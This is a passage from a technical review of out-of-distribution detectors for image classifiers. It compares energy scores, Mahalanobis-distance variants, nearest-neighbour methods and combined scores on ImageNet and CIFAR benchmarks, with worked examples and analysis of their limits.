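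A single covariance matrix is then too wide for some classes and too narrow for others. Inputs with long feature vectors received large distances and inputs with short ones received small distances, whether or not they were novel. The Mahalanobis detector therefore often accepts plain one-colour images and simple noise, because they activate the network weakly and so have short feature vectors.

Mahalanobis++ divides every feature vector by its length before doing anything else:

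$$\hat z = \frac{z}{\lVert z \rVert}.$$

The class means, the covariance matrix and the test distance all use $\hat z$, so only the direction of the features matters. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary images, normalization reduced the share of NINCO images that the SwinV2-B detector wrongly accepted from 58.2% to 31.3%. NINCO is a set of new-class photographs from which researchers removed any that belonged to ImageNet's classes. Normalization also spread false alarms more evenly, across 728 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes instead of 634.

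Müller and Hein repeated the comparison on 44 ImageNet networks and five sets of novel images. The average share of novel images accepted fell from 42.5% with the original Mahalanobis distance to 34.9% with Mahalanobis++. The energy score accepted 53.0% and the nearest-neighbour score 48.9%. Two hybrids that use both features and logits, ViM and NNGuide, accepted 41.9% and 44.8% respectively. They also ran 17 simple noise tests, counting a test as failed if the detector accepted more than 10% of the images. The original distance failed between 5 and 14 of these tests on three networks, while Mahalanobis++ failed none.

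Normalization made detection worse on three of the 44 networks. Two were transformers trained with a particular mix of data augmentation and regularization, and their feature lengths were already close to what the Gaussian model predicts. On the larger one, the share of out-of-distribution inputs accepted rose from 21.0% to 23.9%. Normalization discards feature length, which can help identify novel inputs.

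Combining normalization with the background subtraction did not help on average. The relative version of Mahalanobis++ accepted 38.9% of novel images, 4 points more than Mahalanobis++ alone. The subtraction also seems to involve a trade-off even without normalization. On ConvNeXtV2-B, it lowered the acceptance rate for NINCO images from 30.3% to 28.1% but raised the rate for textures from 30.4% to 33.2%. That fits Kamoi and Kobayashi's finding that the shared directions can hold the evidence that identifies plainly different inputs.

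### Using the distances to all the other classes

All the versions so far keep only the best-matching class. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, noticed that an ordinary image tends to be close to one class mean and about equally far from the rest. A novel image is more often moderately far from all of them. The variance of the distances across classes is therefore higher for ordinary images. MahaVar starts from Mahalanobis++ and subtracts a multiple of that variance:

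$$S(x) = \min_c M_c(x) - \alpha \operatorname{Var}_c\big[M_c(x)\big].$$

In an invented example with four classes, an ordinary image has squared distances of 5, 30, 30 and 30, and a novel one has 5, 12, 15 and 16. Mahalanobis++ cannot separate them because the nearest distance is 5 for both. The variance of the four distances is 117.2 for the ordinary image and 18.5 for the novel one. Subtracting $\alpha = 0.05$ times the variance from the nearest distance gives scores of −0.9 for the ordinary image and 4.1 for the novel one.

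Kim and Yoon explain the pattern through neural collapse, in which each class's features tend to gather tightly around their mean late in training, while the means spread out at equal distances from one another. In the extreme case, which real networks only approach, an ordinary input has a squared distance of zero to its own class's mean and $K^2$ to each of the other $C - 1$ means, where $K$ is the distance between means. The variance of these $C$ squared distances is $(C-1)K^4/C^2$.

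On ImageNet, averaged over three networks, MahaVar raised the AUROC from 87.8% to 88.6%. At a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images, it reduced the share of novel images accepted from 47.4% to 44.7%. The variance alone is a weak detector, with an AUROC of 59.9%. It also needs enough features to be useful, because $C$ equally spaced means require at least $C - 1$ dimensions. With 1,000 classes, the AUROC gain was about 1.2 points on networks with 2,048 and 1,024 features, but 0.3 points on one with 768.

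These gains are modest for a method that adds a setting to tune. Kim and Yoon chose $\alpha$ on the benchmark's validation data, which includes novel images, and the best value differed between networks. On the ResNet-50, raising $\alpha$ from 0.05 to 0.2 cut the validation AUROC from 92.8% to 89.3%. They also tried a ratio of the two quantities, which needs no $\alpha$. On the same network, it did slightly better than the tuned version (88.4% against 88.2%).

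### Reading earlier layers

A network's early layers respond to edges and textures, while later layers mainly keep what distinguishes the classes, so a novelty that is obvious in an earlier layer may be hard to detect in the last one. Lee and colleagues therefore computed a Mahalanobis distance at several layers and took a weighted sum. They also changed each input's pixels slightly in the direction that reduces its distance, which widened the gap between ordinary and novel images. Together, these additions raised the AUROC on house numbers from 93.9% to 99.1%.

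That result depended on having examples of the out-of-distribution inputs, because Lee and colleagues fitted the layer weights on a sample of CIFAR-10 and house-number images. When they fitted the weights on adversarial images instead, the AUROC was 95.5%. For a CIFAR-100 network, the same change reduced the AUROC from 98.4% to 84.4%.

*MM++* (Hossain, Bhuian and colleagues, 2026) normalizes the features of the penultimate layer and of one earlier layer, joins them into one vector, and computes a single Mahalanobis distance with one covariance matrix, without fitting weights. Because the matrix covers both layers, the distance can detect an input whose features look normal in each layer but do not normally occur together, just as $(3, -3)$ was unusual only as a combination. Adding separate distances for each layer would miss such an input.

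To choose the earlier layer using only ordinary data, Hossain and colleagues measure how evenly the variance is spread across directions. They divide each eigenvalue by the total, compute the entropy $H_l = -\sum_i \bar\lambda_i \ln \bar\lambda_i$ of these shares at layer $l$, and divide it by the number of features $D_l$. They select the layer where $H_l/D_l$ drops most from the previous layer, on the theory that the network is discarding irrelevant detail there.

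The longer vector makes the covariance harder to estimate, and any error in a small eigenvalue grows when the distance divides by it. MM++ uses Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which replaces each eigenvalue $\lambda_d$ with

$$(1 - \gamma)\lambda_d + \gamma \bar\lambda,$$

where $\bar\lambda$ is now the average eigenvalue and the training data determine $\gamma$. If $\bar\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, a direction with a variance of 0.0001 has its weight cut from 10,000 to 99, while directions with average variance keep theirs.

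On a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, MM++ raised the average AUROC from 89.8% for Mahalanobis++ to 92.2%. Most of the gain came from texture images, where AUROC rose from 89.3% to 97.0%, while detection of iNaturalist images became slightly worse. X-Mahalanobis, which also uses features from many layers but fine-tunes the classifier, reached 94.3%.

Hossain and colleagues also ran tests on ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet with many training images for some classes and few for others. The average AUROC rose from 80.2% to 83.9%, but four of the six test sets contained altered or newly collected images of known classes, which would count as ordinary in other benchmarks. On the two sets of new classes, the gain was at most one point. On corrupted images, the AUROC rose from 74.9% to 84.4%. Shrinkage seems to have mattered more than the extra layer, since the two-layer detector reached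 only 76.1% without it.

### Nearest neighbours instead of class means

A class mean can be a poor summary of a class. Suppose a class's training examples form two clusters, at −5 and 5 along some direction, with nothing in between. The mean is 0, so an input at 0 gets a Mahalanobis distance of zero even though no training example is near it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by measuring distance to the training examples themselves. In the paper's statistical test of a trained network's features, no class was Gaussian.

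The kNN detector computes the features of every training example, scales each vector to length 1 and stores them all in a bank. For a new input it does the same scaling, measures the distance to every stored vector, sorts the distances and returns the $k$-th smallest, $r_k$. A large $r_k$ means that few training examples are nearby. The method needs no class labels, and it amounts to a density estimate. With $N$ stored examples, the estimated density at $z$ is

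$$\hat p(z) = \frac{k-1}{N \cdot V(r_k)},$$

where $V(r_k)$ is the volume of a ball of radius $r_k$.

Scaling features to length 1 matters even more for nearest-neighbour detectors than for the Mahalanobis distance. In Sun and colleagues' ImageNet network, ordinary images had longer features than novel ones, and longer vectors can be farther apart even when they point in similar directions. For example, two vectors of length 20 that point 30 degrees apart are 10.4 units apart, while two vectors of length 4 at right angles are only 5.7 apart, so the worse match looks closer. After scaling, the distances are 0.5 and 1.4, so the better match is closer. In Sun and colleagues' test, the share of novel images that the detector accepted fell by 61 percentage points with scaling.

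With $k = 1$, a single odd or mislabelled training image could make a novel input look familiar. If $k$ is larger than the number of training images in a class, the $k$-th neighbour of an ordinary input from that class must come from another class. Sun and colleagues tried values from 1 to 5,000 on validation data and chose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet, which has roughly 1,000 images per class. Averaging the $k$ smallest distances worked about as well as using the $k$-th alone. Small classes may explain why kNN's AUROC was only 53.3%, barely better than guessing, in Hossain and colleagues' test on the unbalanced ImageNet-LT.

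Sun and colleagues' best-known result is that kNN reduced FPR@95, the share of novel images accepted when 95% of ordinary images are accepted, by 24.77 percentage points on ImageNet. kNN accepted 38.5% of novel images, compared with 63.2% for SSD+, a Mahalanobis detector. Both used a ResNet-50 with contrastive training, which pulls the features of same-class images together. On a conventionally trained ResNet-50, kNN accepted 54.7%, the energy score 58.4% and the original Mahalanobis detector 87.4%. kNN's small lead over energy came entirely from textures, where kNN accepted 10.9% and energy 53.7%. Energy did better on the other three test sets and had the higher average AUROC, 86.2% against 84.4%.

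kNN's advantage over Mahalanobis detectors has since largely disappeared on ImageNet. In Müller and Hein's comparison on a contrastively trained ResNet-50, Mahalanobis++ wrongly accepted 44.5% of novel images and kNN 47.0%. kNN can still do better on smaller problems. Kim and Yoon report an AUROC of 91.8% for kNN on CIFAR-10, compared with 91.1% for MahaVar.

### Distances in high dimensions

In a space with many dimensions, random points tend to be almost equally far from one another. Ghosal, Sun and Li (2024), in *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, cite a 1999 result on the distances from one random point to a set of others. As the number of dimensions grows, the gap between the largest and smallest distances, divided by the smallest, approaches zero.

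They illustrate this with 50,000 points scattered evenly in a cube with sides of length 1. A smaller cube that holds ten of them has a volume of $10/50{,}000 = 0.0002$. In two dimensions, its sides are 0.014 long, so the ten points are close together. In ten dimensions its sides are 0.43 long, and in 2,048 dimensions they are 0.996, nearly as long as those of the full cube.

Ghosal and colleagues also derive a bound on how well kNN can separate the dense regions of the feature space from the sparse ones. If $\Delta$ is the true difference in average density between the two and $\hat\Delta$ the difference that kNN estimates, then for $m$ features

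$$\hat\Delta \ge \Delta - O\Big(\big(\tfrac{k}{N}\big)^{1/m} + k^{-1/2}\Big).$$

For $k = 50$ and $N = 50{,}000$, the term that depends on $m$ is 0.03 with two features and 0.99 with 512. The bound leaves out an unknown constant, so it shows only that the guarantee weakens as features are added, not how often a given detector will fail.

Trained features are also spread very unevenly across directions. In Kamoi and Kobayashi's network, nine directions accounted for about 70% of the variance within classes, so the data effectively occupied far fewer than 512 dimensions. This is probably why kNN can work even with 2,048 features.

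Ghosal and colleagues address this by retraining the classifier so that each class's logit depends only on the features that contribute most to it. On CIFAR-100, this reduced the share of novel images that kNN accepted from 47.2% to 31.3% without hurting classification. However, the detector still measures distance over the full feature vector, so the gain may come from better-organised features rather than a smaller space. The method is also not post-hoc, since it requires retraining.

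### Memory, speed and access to training data

The energy score needs only the classifier and some ordinary data for setting a threshold. Feature-based detectors also need the training set, and the amount of data they store from it varies greatly. The table gives figures for a conventionally trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Sun and colleagues measured the times, which include running the network. The sizes are calculated from the number of features, at four bytes per number.

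| Detector | What it stores | Size | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Nothing extra | 0 | 7.0 ms |
| Mahalanobis | 1,000 class means and a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix | 25 MB | 35.8 ms |
| kNN, full bank | 1.28 million feature vectors | 10.5 GB | 10.3 ms |
| kNN, 1% of the bank | 12,800 feature vectors | 105 MB | 7.0 ms |

The detector works about as well with a small fraction of the bank. When Sun and colleagues kept a random 1% of the training images and reduced $k$ from 1,000 to 10 to match, the detector accepted 54.3% of novel images, compared with 54.7% with the full bank. They used exact search through Faiss, a library for finding nearest neighbours, and note that approximate search can handle billions of vectors in milliseconds.

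The Mahalanobis detector is slow mostly because of how it is implemented. Multiplying all features by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ turns the Mahalanobis distance into a Euclidean distance. An engineer can transform the class means in advance and each new input once, instead of using the full matrix separately for each of the 1,000 classes.

Access to the training data can limit the use of these detectors more than memory does. Müller and Hein point out that the strongest networks are often pre-trained on datasets that may not be public. An engineer who downloads such a network can still compute means or fill a bank using ordinary data for the task. Someone who has the classifier but no suitable data can compute an energy score but neither of the distances.

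Once the features are available, adding a class takes little computation. Lee and colleagues compute the new class's mean and covariance, then update the shared covariance matrix as a weighted average. With $C$ existing classes, the old matrix has weight $C/(C+1)$ and the new one has weight $1/(C+1)$. A kNN detector only needs the new class's feature vectors added to its bank. Both detectors then stop flagging the new class without retraining, although the classifier's head still has no output for it.

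## Why can one signal miss what the other catches?

The energy score and the Mahalanobis distance start from the same feature vector, but the energy depends on only part of it. The head computes the logits as $f = Wz + b$. Any feature vector splits into two perpendicular parts, $z = z_{\text{read}} + z_{\text{unread}}$. The read part lies in the directions spanned by the rows of $W$, and the unread part is whatever remains. Every row of $W$ is perpendicular to the unread part, so

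$$f = W z_{\text{read}} + W z_{\text{unread}} + b = W z_{\text{read}} + b.$$

A change in the unread part doesn't affect any of the logits, so it doesn't affect the energy, the maximum softmax probability or any other logit-based score.

In the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, at least 502 of the 512 feature directions have no effect on the head's output. The same is true of at least 1,048 of the 2,048 directions in the ImageNet ResNet-50.

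Feature-based distances cover both parts, but ordinary variation in the many other directions can hide a change in one or two.

### An example with 512 features

Suppose a classifier has two classes, A and B, and 512 features. Class A has a mean of 8 on feature 1, class B has a mean of 8 on feature 2, and all other means are zero. Within each class, the features vary independently with a variance of 1. The head uses feature 1 as the logit for A and feature 2 as the logit for B, and ignores the other 510.

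Ordinary inputs from class A have logits near 8 and 0, so their energies average about −8, with a standard deviation of about 1. Each input's squared Mahalanobis distance is the sum of 512 squared deviations, and these distances average 512, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2 \times 512} = 32$.

Suppose that novel inputs look like class A except for a shift of squared length 200, spread evenly over the 510 features that the head ignores. Each feature moves by only about 0.6 standard deviations. The logits have the same distribution as before, so the energy has an AUROC of 0.5. The squared distance rises to about 712, more than six standard deviations above its usual value.

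If the novel inputs instead differ only in feature 1, with a mean of 4 rather than 8, the energy rises from −8 to about −4, or four standard deviations, which is enough for near-perfect detection. The squared distance rises by only $4^2 = 16$, or half a standard deviation, and its AUROC is about 0.64. The variation in the other 511 features hides most of the change. A Mahalanobis distance computed from features 1 and 2 alone would have an AUROC of 0.99.

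Both scores miss the same shift of 4 in a single unread feature, even though a detector using only that feature would separate the two groups almost perfectly.

| How the novel inputs differ from class A | AUROC, energy | AUROC, squared distance | AUROC, detector that knows the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared shift of 200 across the unread features | 0.50 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| Top logit lowered from 8 to 4 | above 0.99 | 0.64 | above 0.99 |
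| Shift of 4 in one unread feature | 0.50 | 0.64 | above 0.99 |

The distance has the same AUROC, 0.64, whether a shift of 4 occurs in a read feature or an unread one. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, proves more generally that if a novelty moves the mean of the features by $\Delta$ and leaves the covariance $\Sigma$ unchanged, the AUROC of a single-Gaussian Mahalanobis detector depends only on the length of the scaled shift, $\lVert \Sigma^{-1/2}\Delta \rVert$, and not on its direction. The energy, by contrast, responds strongly to a few directions, but training selected those directions for telling A from B.

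### Misses in trained networks

Real networks also produce ordinary logits for some novel images. Li and colleagues tested ImageNet networks on Textures, a collection of photos of surfaces, and found that logit-based detectors did about as well as guessing on the "striped" class. A ResNet-50 assigned many of the striped images to one of its ImageNet classes with high confidence.

The reverse problem also occurs, where ordinary images have unusual logits. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, which makes the network's prediction uncertain. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find these photographs, then tested how well logit-based detectors could separate them from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from new classes. The AUROC was only around 0.6. The photographs with several labels come from the same source as the training data, so a detector that flags them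 is responding to ambiguity.

In *ViM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) found that both kinds of score missed novel inputs on the same network, a large ResNet called BiT trained on ImageNet. They compared the energy with the residual, the length of the part of the feature vector outside the 1,000 directions in which the training features vary most. On Textures, the residual had an AUROC of 97.7% and the energy 81.1%. On the plants and animals of iNaturalist, the energy had 84.5% and the residual 76.8%. The average residual was 8.16 for Textures but only 4.65 for iNaturalist, the lowest of the four novel sets, so the directions outside those 1,000 contained less evidence that the iNaturalist images were novel.

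The residual's directions come from the variance of the training data, not the head's weights. NuSA, an older score that Wang and colleagues also tested, uses the head's own split and measures what share of the feature vector's length lies in the read part. It reached 95.5% on Textures, which is direct evidence that the unread part can reveal novelties the energy misses.

The pattern did not hold for a vision transformer pretrained on a much larger dataset before its ImageNet training. On this network, the energy did at least as well as the residual on all four novel sets. The network has 768 features for 1,000 classes, so every feature direction may have at least some effect on its logits.

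Even without completely unread directions, the energy is insensitive to most changes in the features. At $T = 1$, its gradient is

$$\nabla_z E = -\sum_k p_k w_k,$$

where $w_k$ is the row of $W$ for class $k$ and $p_k$ is that class's softmax probability. When one class has a probability close to 1, the sum is almost exactly that class's row. A small change perpendicular to that row then has hardly any effect on the energy.

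Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) argue in *COSTARR* that training makes many of a class's weights small because each class has to ignore features that serve other classes. For one ImageNet class, the average top logit was 8.96 on 40 ordinary images and 8.14 on the new-class images that the network most confidently assigned to it. Their score multiplies a rescaled logit by how closely the features, both before and after weighting, match the class average. It averaged 0.647 for the ordinary images and 0.369 for the new ones. These figures illustrate only one class, and averages do not show how much the two groups overlap.

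### CORE's split and the ImageNet-O result

*CORE* turns the same idea into a detector. For an input with predicted class $\hat y$, it splits the features into a part along that class's row and a perpendicular residual:

$$z_{\parallel} = \frac{z \cdot w_{\hat y}}{\lVert w_{\hat y} \rVert^2}\, w_{\hat y}, \qquad z_{\perp} = z - z_{\parallel}.$$

The top logit depends only on $z_{\parallel}$ and the head's bias. The logits of the other classes still depend on $z_{\perp}$, so *CORE* goes too far in describing it as everything the classifier discards. But when a prediction is confident, the energy barely changes with small changes in $z_{\perp}$.

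To score the residual, *CORE* averages the residuals of each class's training images to find a typical direction for that class. It then takes the cosine of the angle between an input's residual and the typical direction for its predicted class. Ordinary images tend to have higher cosines than novel ones. About 13 training images per class were enough for ImageNet. The final detector standardizes the cosine and the negative energy, using their means and standard deviations on training data, and adds them.

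The clearest case is ImageNet-O, a set of photographs from classes outside ImageNet's 1,000. On a ResNet-50, cosines separate ordinary images from ImageNet-O images much better than energies, which overlap heavily. The table gives AUROCs for the same network on ImageNet-O and on SSB-Hard, another set of new classes that resemble the training classes. Detectors that needed training images used about 1% of the training set.

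| Detector | ImageNet-O | SSB-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 75.0% | 70.3% |
| kNN | 89.1% | 49.3% |
| Mahalanobis | 86.0% | 46.2% |
| Mahalanobis, normalized features | 95.3% | 59.0% |
| *CORE* | 92.9% | 67.6% |

The three distances also beat the energy on ImageNet-O, so the result shows that the features contain a signal the energy misses, but not that *CORE*'s split is the best way to extract it. ImageNet-O also selects for images on which logit-based scores fail. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) built the dataset by keeping only new-class images to which a ResNet-50 gave high confidence. On SSB-Hard, the energy beats all three distances, two of which do slightly worse than guessing.

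The difference is smaller when averaged over eight novel sets. The cosine alone beat the energy by 2.3 to 4.2 points on three ImageNet networks and lost by 0.9 to 5.0 points on two CIFAR-100 networks. ImageNet-O alone could account for all of the 2.3-point lead on the ResNet-50, but at most about half of the 4.2-point lead on Swin-B, a transformer.

Adding the two scores worked better than using either one alone on all five networks. The average AUROC was 84.9% for the sum, 80.6% for the energy and 81.3% for the cosine. *CORE* attributes this to the scores failing nearly independently, which it says follows from $z_{\parallel}$ and $z_{\perp}$ being perpendicular. But perpendicular components of a vector can still be correlated. On ordinary inputs, the correlation between the two scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.49 across the networks. The network with the highest correlation also gained the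 most from adding the scores, 3.6 points over its better single score, so low correlation cannot be the whole explanation.

### When the features themselves overlap

The energy and the distances are both computed from the features $z$. If a novel input has the same features as an ordinary one, no formula applied to those features can distinguish the two inputs, including one that combines both signals.

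Li and colleagues produced this failure by training a ResNet-18 to about 95% accuracy on only three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks), then testing it on dogs. A network can tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks without the features that separate cats from dogs, and the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537. In a similar test, a small network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks, about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

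*Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) describes the same limit in anomaly detection, where detectors consistently miss anomalies when the encoder does not capture the features that distinguish them. An attacker can also create this kind of overlap on purpose.

A classifier with two or three classes is an extreme case, because networks trained on more varied data learn more features. Li and colleagues estimated how much overlap remains in ImageNet networks by training a linear classifier to tell ordinary images from novel ones by their features. They treated its AUROC on held-out images as an upper bound for any feature-based detector, and called the shortfall from 100% irreducible error. On ImageNet-OOD, the shortfall was still above 5% for the largest network they tested, which was trained on internet-scale data. "Irreducible" overstates the result a little, because a nonlinear classifier might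 find differences that a linear one misses.

Much of the remaining error came from the problem in the last row of the 512-feature table, where the features contained the information but the detector had no way to locate it. Li and colleagues found the directions in which the features of ordinary and novel inputs, taken together, varied most. They kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever number gave the Mahalanobis distance its highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For the transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis distance and the linear classifier.

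An engineer without examples of novel inputs could not have made that choice. On a small vision transformer, the 32 directions that worked well for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist. A more accurate model of the ordinary data does not solve the problem either. When Li and colleagues gradually replaced the covariance matrix of a ResNet-50's features with the identity matrix, the model fitted ordinary images less well, but its detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved.

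Balachandran measured a similar gap on a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the novel set. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples from both datasets had an AUROC of 0.953, while the better of the Mahalanobis and kNN detectors had 0.635. The gap was usually much smaller when the novel images plainly differed from the training classes.

However, a classifier trained on novel examples can overstate how well novelty can be detected, because it can separate two groups even when neither is novel. In one of Balachandran's tests on documents, the supposedly novel class was memos, which the network had seen in training. The labelled classifier still separated them perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000, while the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.555, which was correct because memos were familiar. After Balachandran retrained the network without memos, the distance scored 0.937.

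*Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) makes a related objection to fitting detectors on novel data. The fitted direction may identify one particular dataset, and testing on held-out images from the same dataset will not reveal this. Li and colleagues tested their linear classifier this way, so part of its advantage may come from quirks of the novel datasets that no general detector could use.

### Is the whole approach misconceived?

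Li and colleagues call the whole approach "a wholly misspecified enterprise, with no easy fix", and combining features with logits does not remove the mismatch they criticize. But a score can still be informative when it doesn't directly measure whether an input is out-of-distribution, just as a smoke alarm helps detect fires by measuring particles in the air.

The reported figures suggest that the detectors have some value. On ImageNet, logit-based detectors caught on average more than a third of the novel images while flagging 5% of the ordinary ones. Random flagging at the same rate would have caught only 5% of the novel images. This is a good tradeoff if a flag just sends an image to a person for a second look, but nowhere near good enough if a missed novel image could cause a crash.

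Results on newer benchmarks vary just as widely. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) reports that none of 21 post-hoc detectors achieved an FPR@95 below 64.4% on its deliberately difficult new test set with any network. It also reports that cleaning 11 older test sets cut the average FPR@95 from 22.6% to 12.2%, so problems in the test data caused nearly half of the apparent errors on those sets.

*MOOD* (2026) tests usefulness more directly, on predictions of material properties. Across 264 settings, every detector given no novel examples to learn from had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance. When the scores were used to choose which predictions to withhold, the detectors closed at best 37% of the gap between random and perfect choices. A detector can therefore have limited practical value even in a field where detectors typically perform near chance.

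Li and colleagues' argument is therefore a good reason not to treat a detector as a guarantee, but not a good reason to avoid using one as a low-compute filter. How well the filter works depends on where a novelty moves the features, and we can't learn that in advance from ordinary data. A good benchmark result is evidence that the filter catches novelties like those in the benchmark, but much weaker evidence that it catches others.

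The alternatives that Li and colleagues examined have similar weaknesses. One is to train the classifier with an extra class for "anything else". They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups. They also tried a diffusion model, a type of image generator, which failed badly on Textures. An engineer who has a finished classifier and no representative examples of what it will face must often choose between using a fallible detector and using none.

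## Which detector does better on new classes and ordinary shifts?

Whether the energy score or a feature-based distance does better depends on the novel images, the network and its training. In the 2020 paper that proposed the energy score for out-of-distribution detection, Liu and colleagues compared it with the Mahalanobis distance on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using the same six sets of novel images. The ranking varied between test sets. The table shows the share of novel images that each detector accepted when it accepted 95% of ordinary ones, so lower figures are better.

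| Novel images | CIFAR-10, energy | CIFAR-10, Mahalanobis | CIFAR-100, energy | CIFAR-100, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 35.6% | 12.9% | 85.8% | 57.5% |
| Textures | 52.8% | 15.0% | 79.4% | 39.4% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 40.1% | 68.6% | 80.6% | 88.8% |
| LSUN, cropped (scenes) | 8.3% | 39.2% | 35.3% | 91.2% |
| LSUN, resized (scenes) | 27.6% | 42.6% | 79.5% | 21.2% |
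| iSUN (scenes) | 33.7% | 44.2% | 81.0% | 26.1% |

On CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis detector did much better on house numbers and textures, while the energy score did better on all four sets of scenes. Averaged over the six sets, the energy score accepted fewer novel images (33.0% against 37.1%), but Mahalanobis had the higher AUROC (93.3% against 91.9%).

Liu and colleagues computed the Mahalanobis distance from the penultimate features alone. Lee and colleagues' strongest 2018 version also used earlier layers, with weights set using novel examples. The 2020 tables therefore report results for a simpler Mahalanobis detector, which an engineer could build without such examples.

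On the CIFAR-100 network, Mahalanobis accepted 91.2% of the cropped LSUN images as in-distribution but only 21.2% of the resized ones, although both sets contain photographs of scenes. It may have been detecting artefacts of the resizing. Zhang and colleagues left the resized set out of OpenOOD v1.5 because its images contain obvious artefacts that make detection trivial. But these artefacts can't fully explain the gap, because on the CIFAR-10 network Mahalanobis did about equally well on both sets.

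For CIFAR-10 networks, Salehi and colleagues concluded that the Mahalanobis distance tends to help with far-OOD images and hurt with near-OOD ones. The Places365 row is an exception, because the energy score did better there even though scenes plainly differ from CIFAR-10's objects.

### A comparison across shifts and networks

In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026) compared about 20 detectors on two kinds of network. They trained VGG-13, an older convolutional design, from scratch and fine-tuned a vision transformer that had been pretrained on ImageNet. Their training sets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with broader labels, and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes.

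They sorted the novel image sets into near, mid and far groups by their distance from the training images in the features of CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. They measured this distance in four ways and used a clustering algorithm to form the groups. For the three CIFAR-based training sets, the near group contained TinyImageNet and the other CIFAR dataset, the mid group contained house numbers, LSUN and iSUN, and the far group contained Places365 and Textures. When TinyImageNet was the training set, the far group contained only house numbers.

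One of their two main measures, AUGRC, is the chance that a system accepts a random input and gets it wrong, averaged over every possible acceptance rate. In the novelty tests, every novel input counts as an error, and Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier kept only the ordinary images that the network classified correctly. If $\pi$ is the share of novel inputs in the test set, then

$$\text{AUGRC} = \frac{\pi^2}{2} + \pi(1-\pi)(1-\text{AUROC}).$$

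On any one test set, AUGRC therefore ranks detectors exactly as AUROC does.

Raw scores from different datasets are hard to compare, so Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier ranked the detectors within each test and averaged the ranks. A Friedman test checked whether the average ranks differed by more than chance would explain. Pairwise tests, corrected for the number of comparisons, then showed which detectors were statistically tied with the best. These were the most consistent leaders:

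| Network | Near shifts | Mid and far shifts |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | Energy, maximum logit, NNGuide | NNGuide, fDBD, CTM |
| Vision transformer | GradNorm, kernel PCA error | GradNorm, kernel PCA error |

NNGuide multiplies the energy score by a measure of similarity to the nearest training examples. fDBD averages the distances from the features to the boundaries between the predicted class and every other class, then divides by the features' distance to the training mean. CTM is the largest cosine between the features and any class's weights in the head. GradNorm multiplies the size of the features by how far the softmax probabilities are from uniform. The kernel PCA error measures how poorly the main nonlinear patterns in the training features reconstruct the new input's features.

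These results favour geometry-aware scores on larger shifts, but not the Mahalanobis distance in particular. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested Mahalanobis but did not single it out as a leader, and they did not test plain kNN. NNGuide also uses the energy score. The mid group for the CIFAR networks includes the resized LSUN images, so artefacts may have influenced some rankings.

Softmax-based scores such as generalised entropy did best on both networks at catching the network's own mistakes on ordinary images. An engineer who mainly wants to catch these mistakes may therefore need a different detector than an engineer who wants to catch new classes.

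### Neural collapse

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier explain these rankings through neural collapse, the pattern behind MahaVar, in which features gather tightly around evenly spaced class means. The $C$ class means become equally distant from the overall mean, and the cosine of the angle between any two, measured from that overall mean, is $-1/(C-1)$. The head's weights for each class also line up with that class's mean, so the network in effect chooses the class with the nearest mean.

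With three classes, the means are 120 degrees apart. With 200 classes, they are almost exactly at right angles.

Suppose that each mean $\mu_c$ has length $R$ and that the head's weights are $w_c = \alpha\mu_c$, with no added constants. An ordinary input then has a top logit of $\alpha R^2$, whatever its class, so one energy threshold suits all the classes. This could explain why the energy and the maximum logit did well on near shifts with VGG-13. For a novel input whose features have length $r$ and lie at an angle $\theta$ to the nearest mean, the top logit is

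$$f_{\max} = \alpha R\, r \cos\theta.$$

The energy depends on both the length and direction of the feature vector, while CTM depends only on $\cos\theta$. With ten classes, $R = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, an ordinary input has a top logit of 10 and a cosine of 1. If a novel input has features of length 5 in the same direction as a class mean, its top logit falls to 5 but its cosine is still 1, so only the energy detects it. CTM does better on a novel input with features of length 20 at 60 degrees to the nearest mean, if the rest of the vector lies in directions that don't affect the logits. The top logit is then 10, the same as for an ordinary input, but the cosine is only 0.5.

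Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier suspect that far-OOD images sometimes have unusually long feature vectors, which would explain why the energy score does poorly on them. But in the ImageNet network that Sun and colleagues studied, novel images had shorter feature vectors than ordinary ones.

The two networks differed most in how well the head's weights lined up with the class means. On a scale where 0 is perfect alignment and 2 is none, VGG-13 scored between 0.03 and 0.13 and the transformer between 0.85 and 1.27. The transformer kept some structure from pretraining after fine-tuning, so the directions of its class weights poorly indicated where ordinary features lie. VGG-13's features were most tightly clustered on TinyImageNet, where CTM did especially well.

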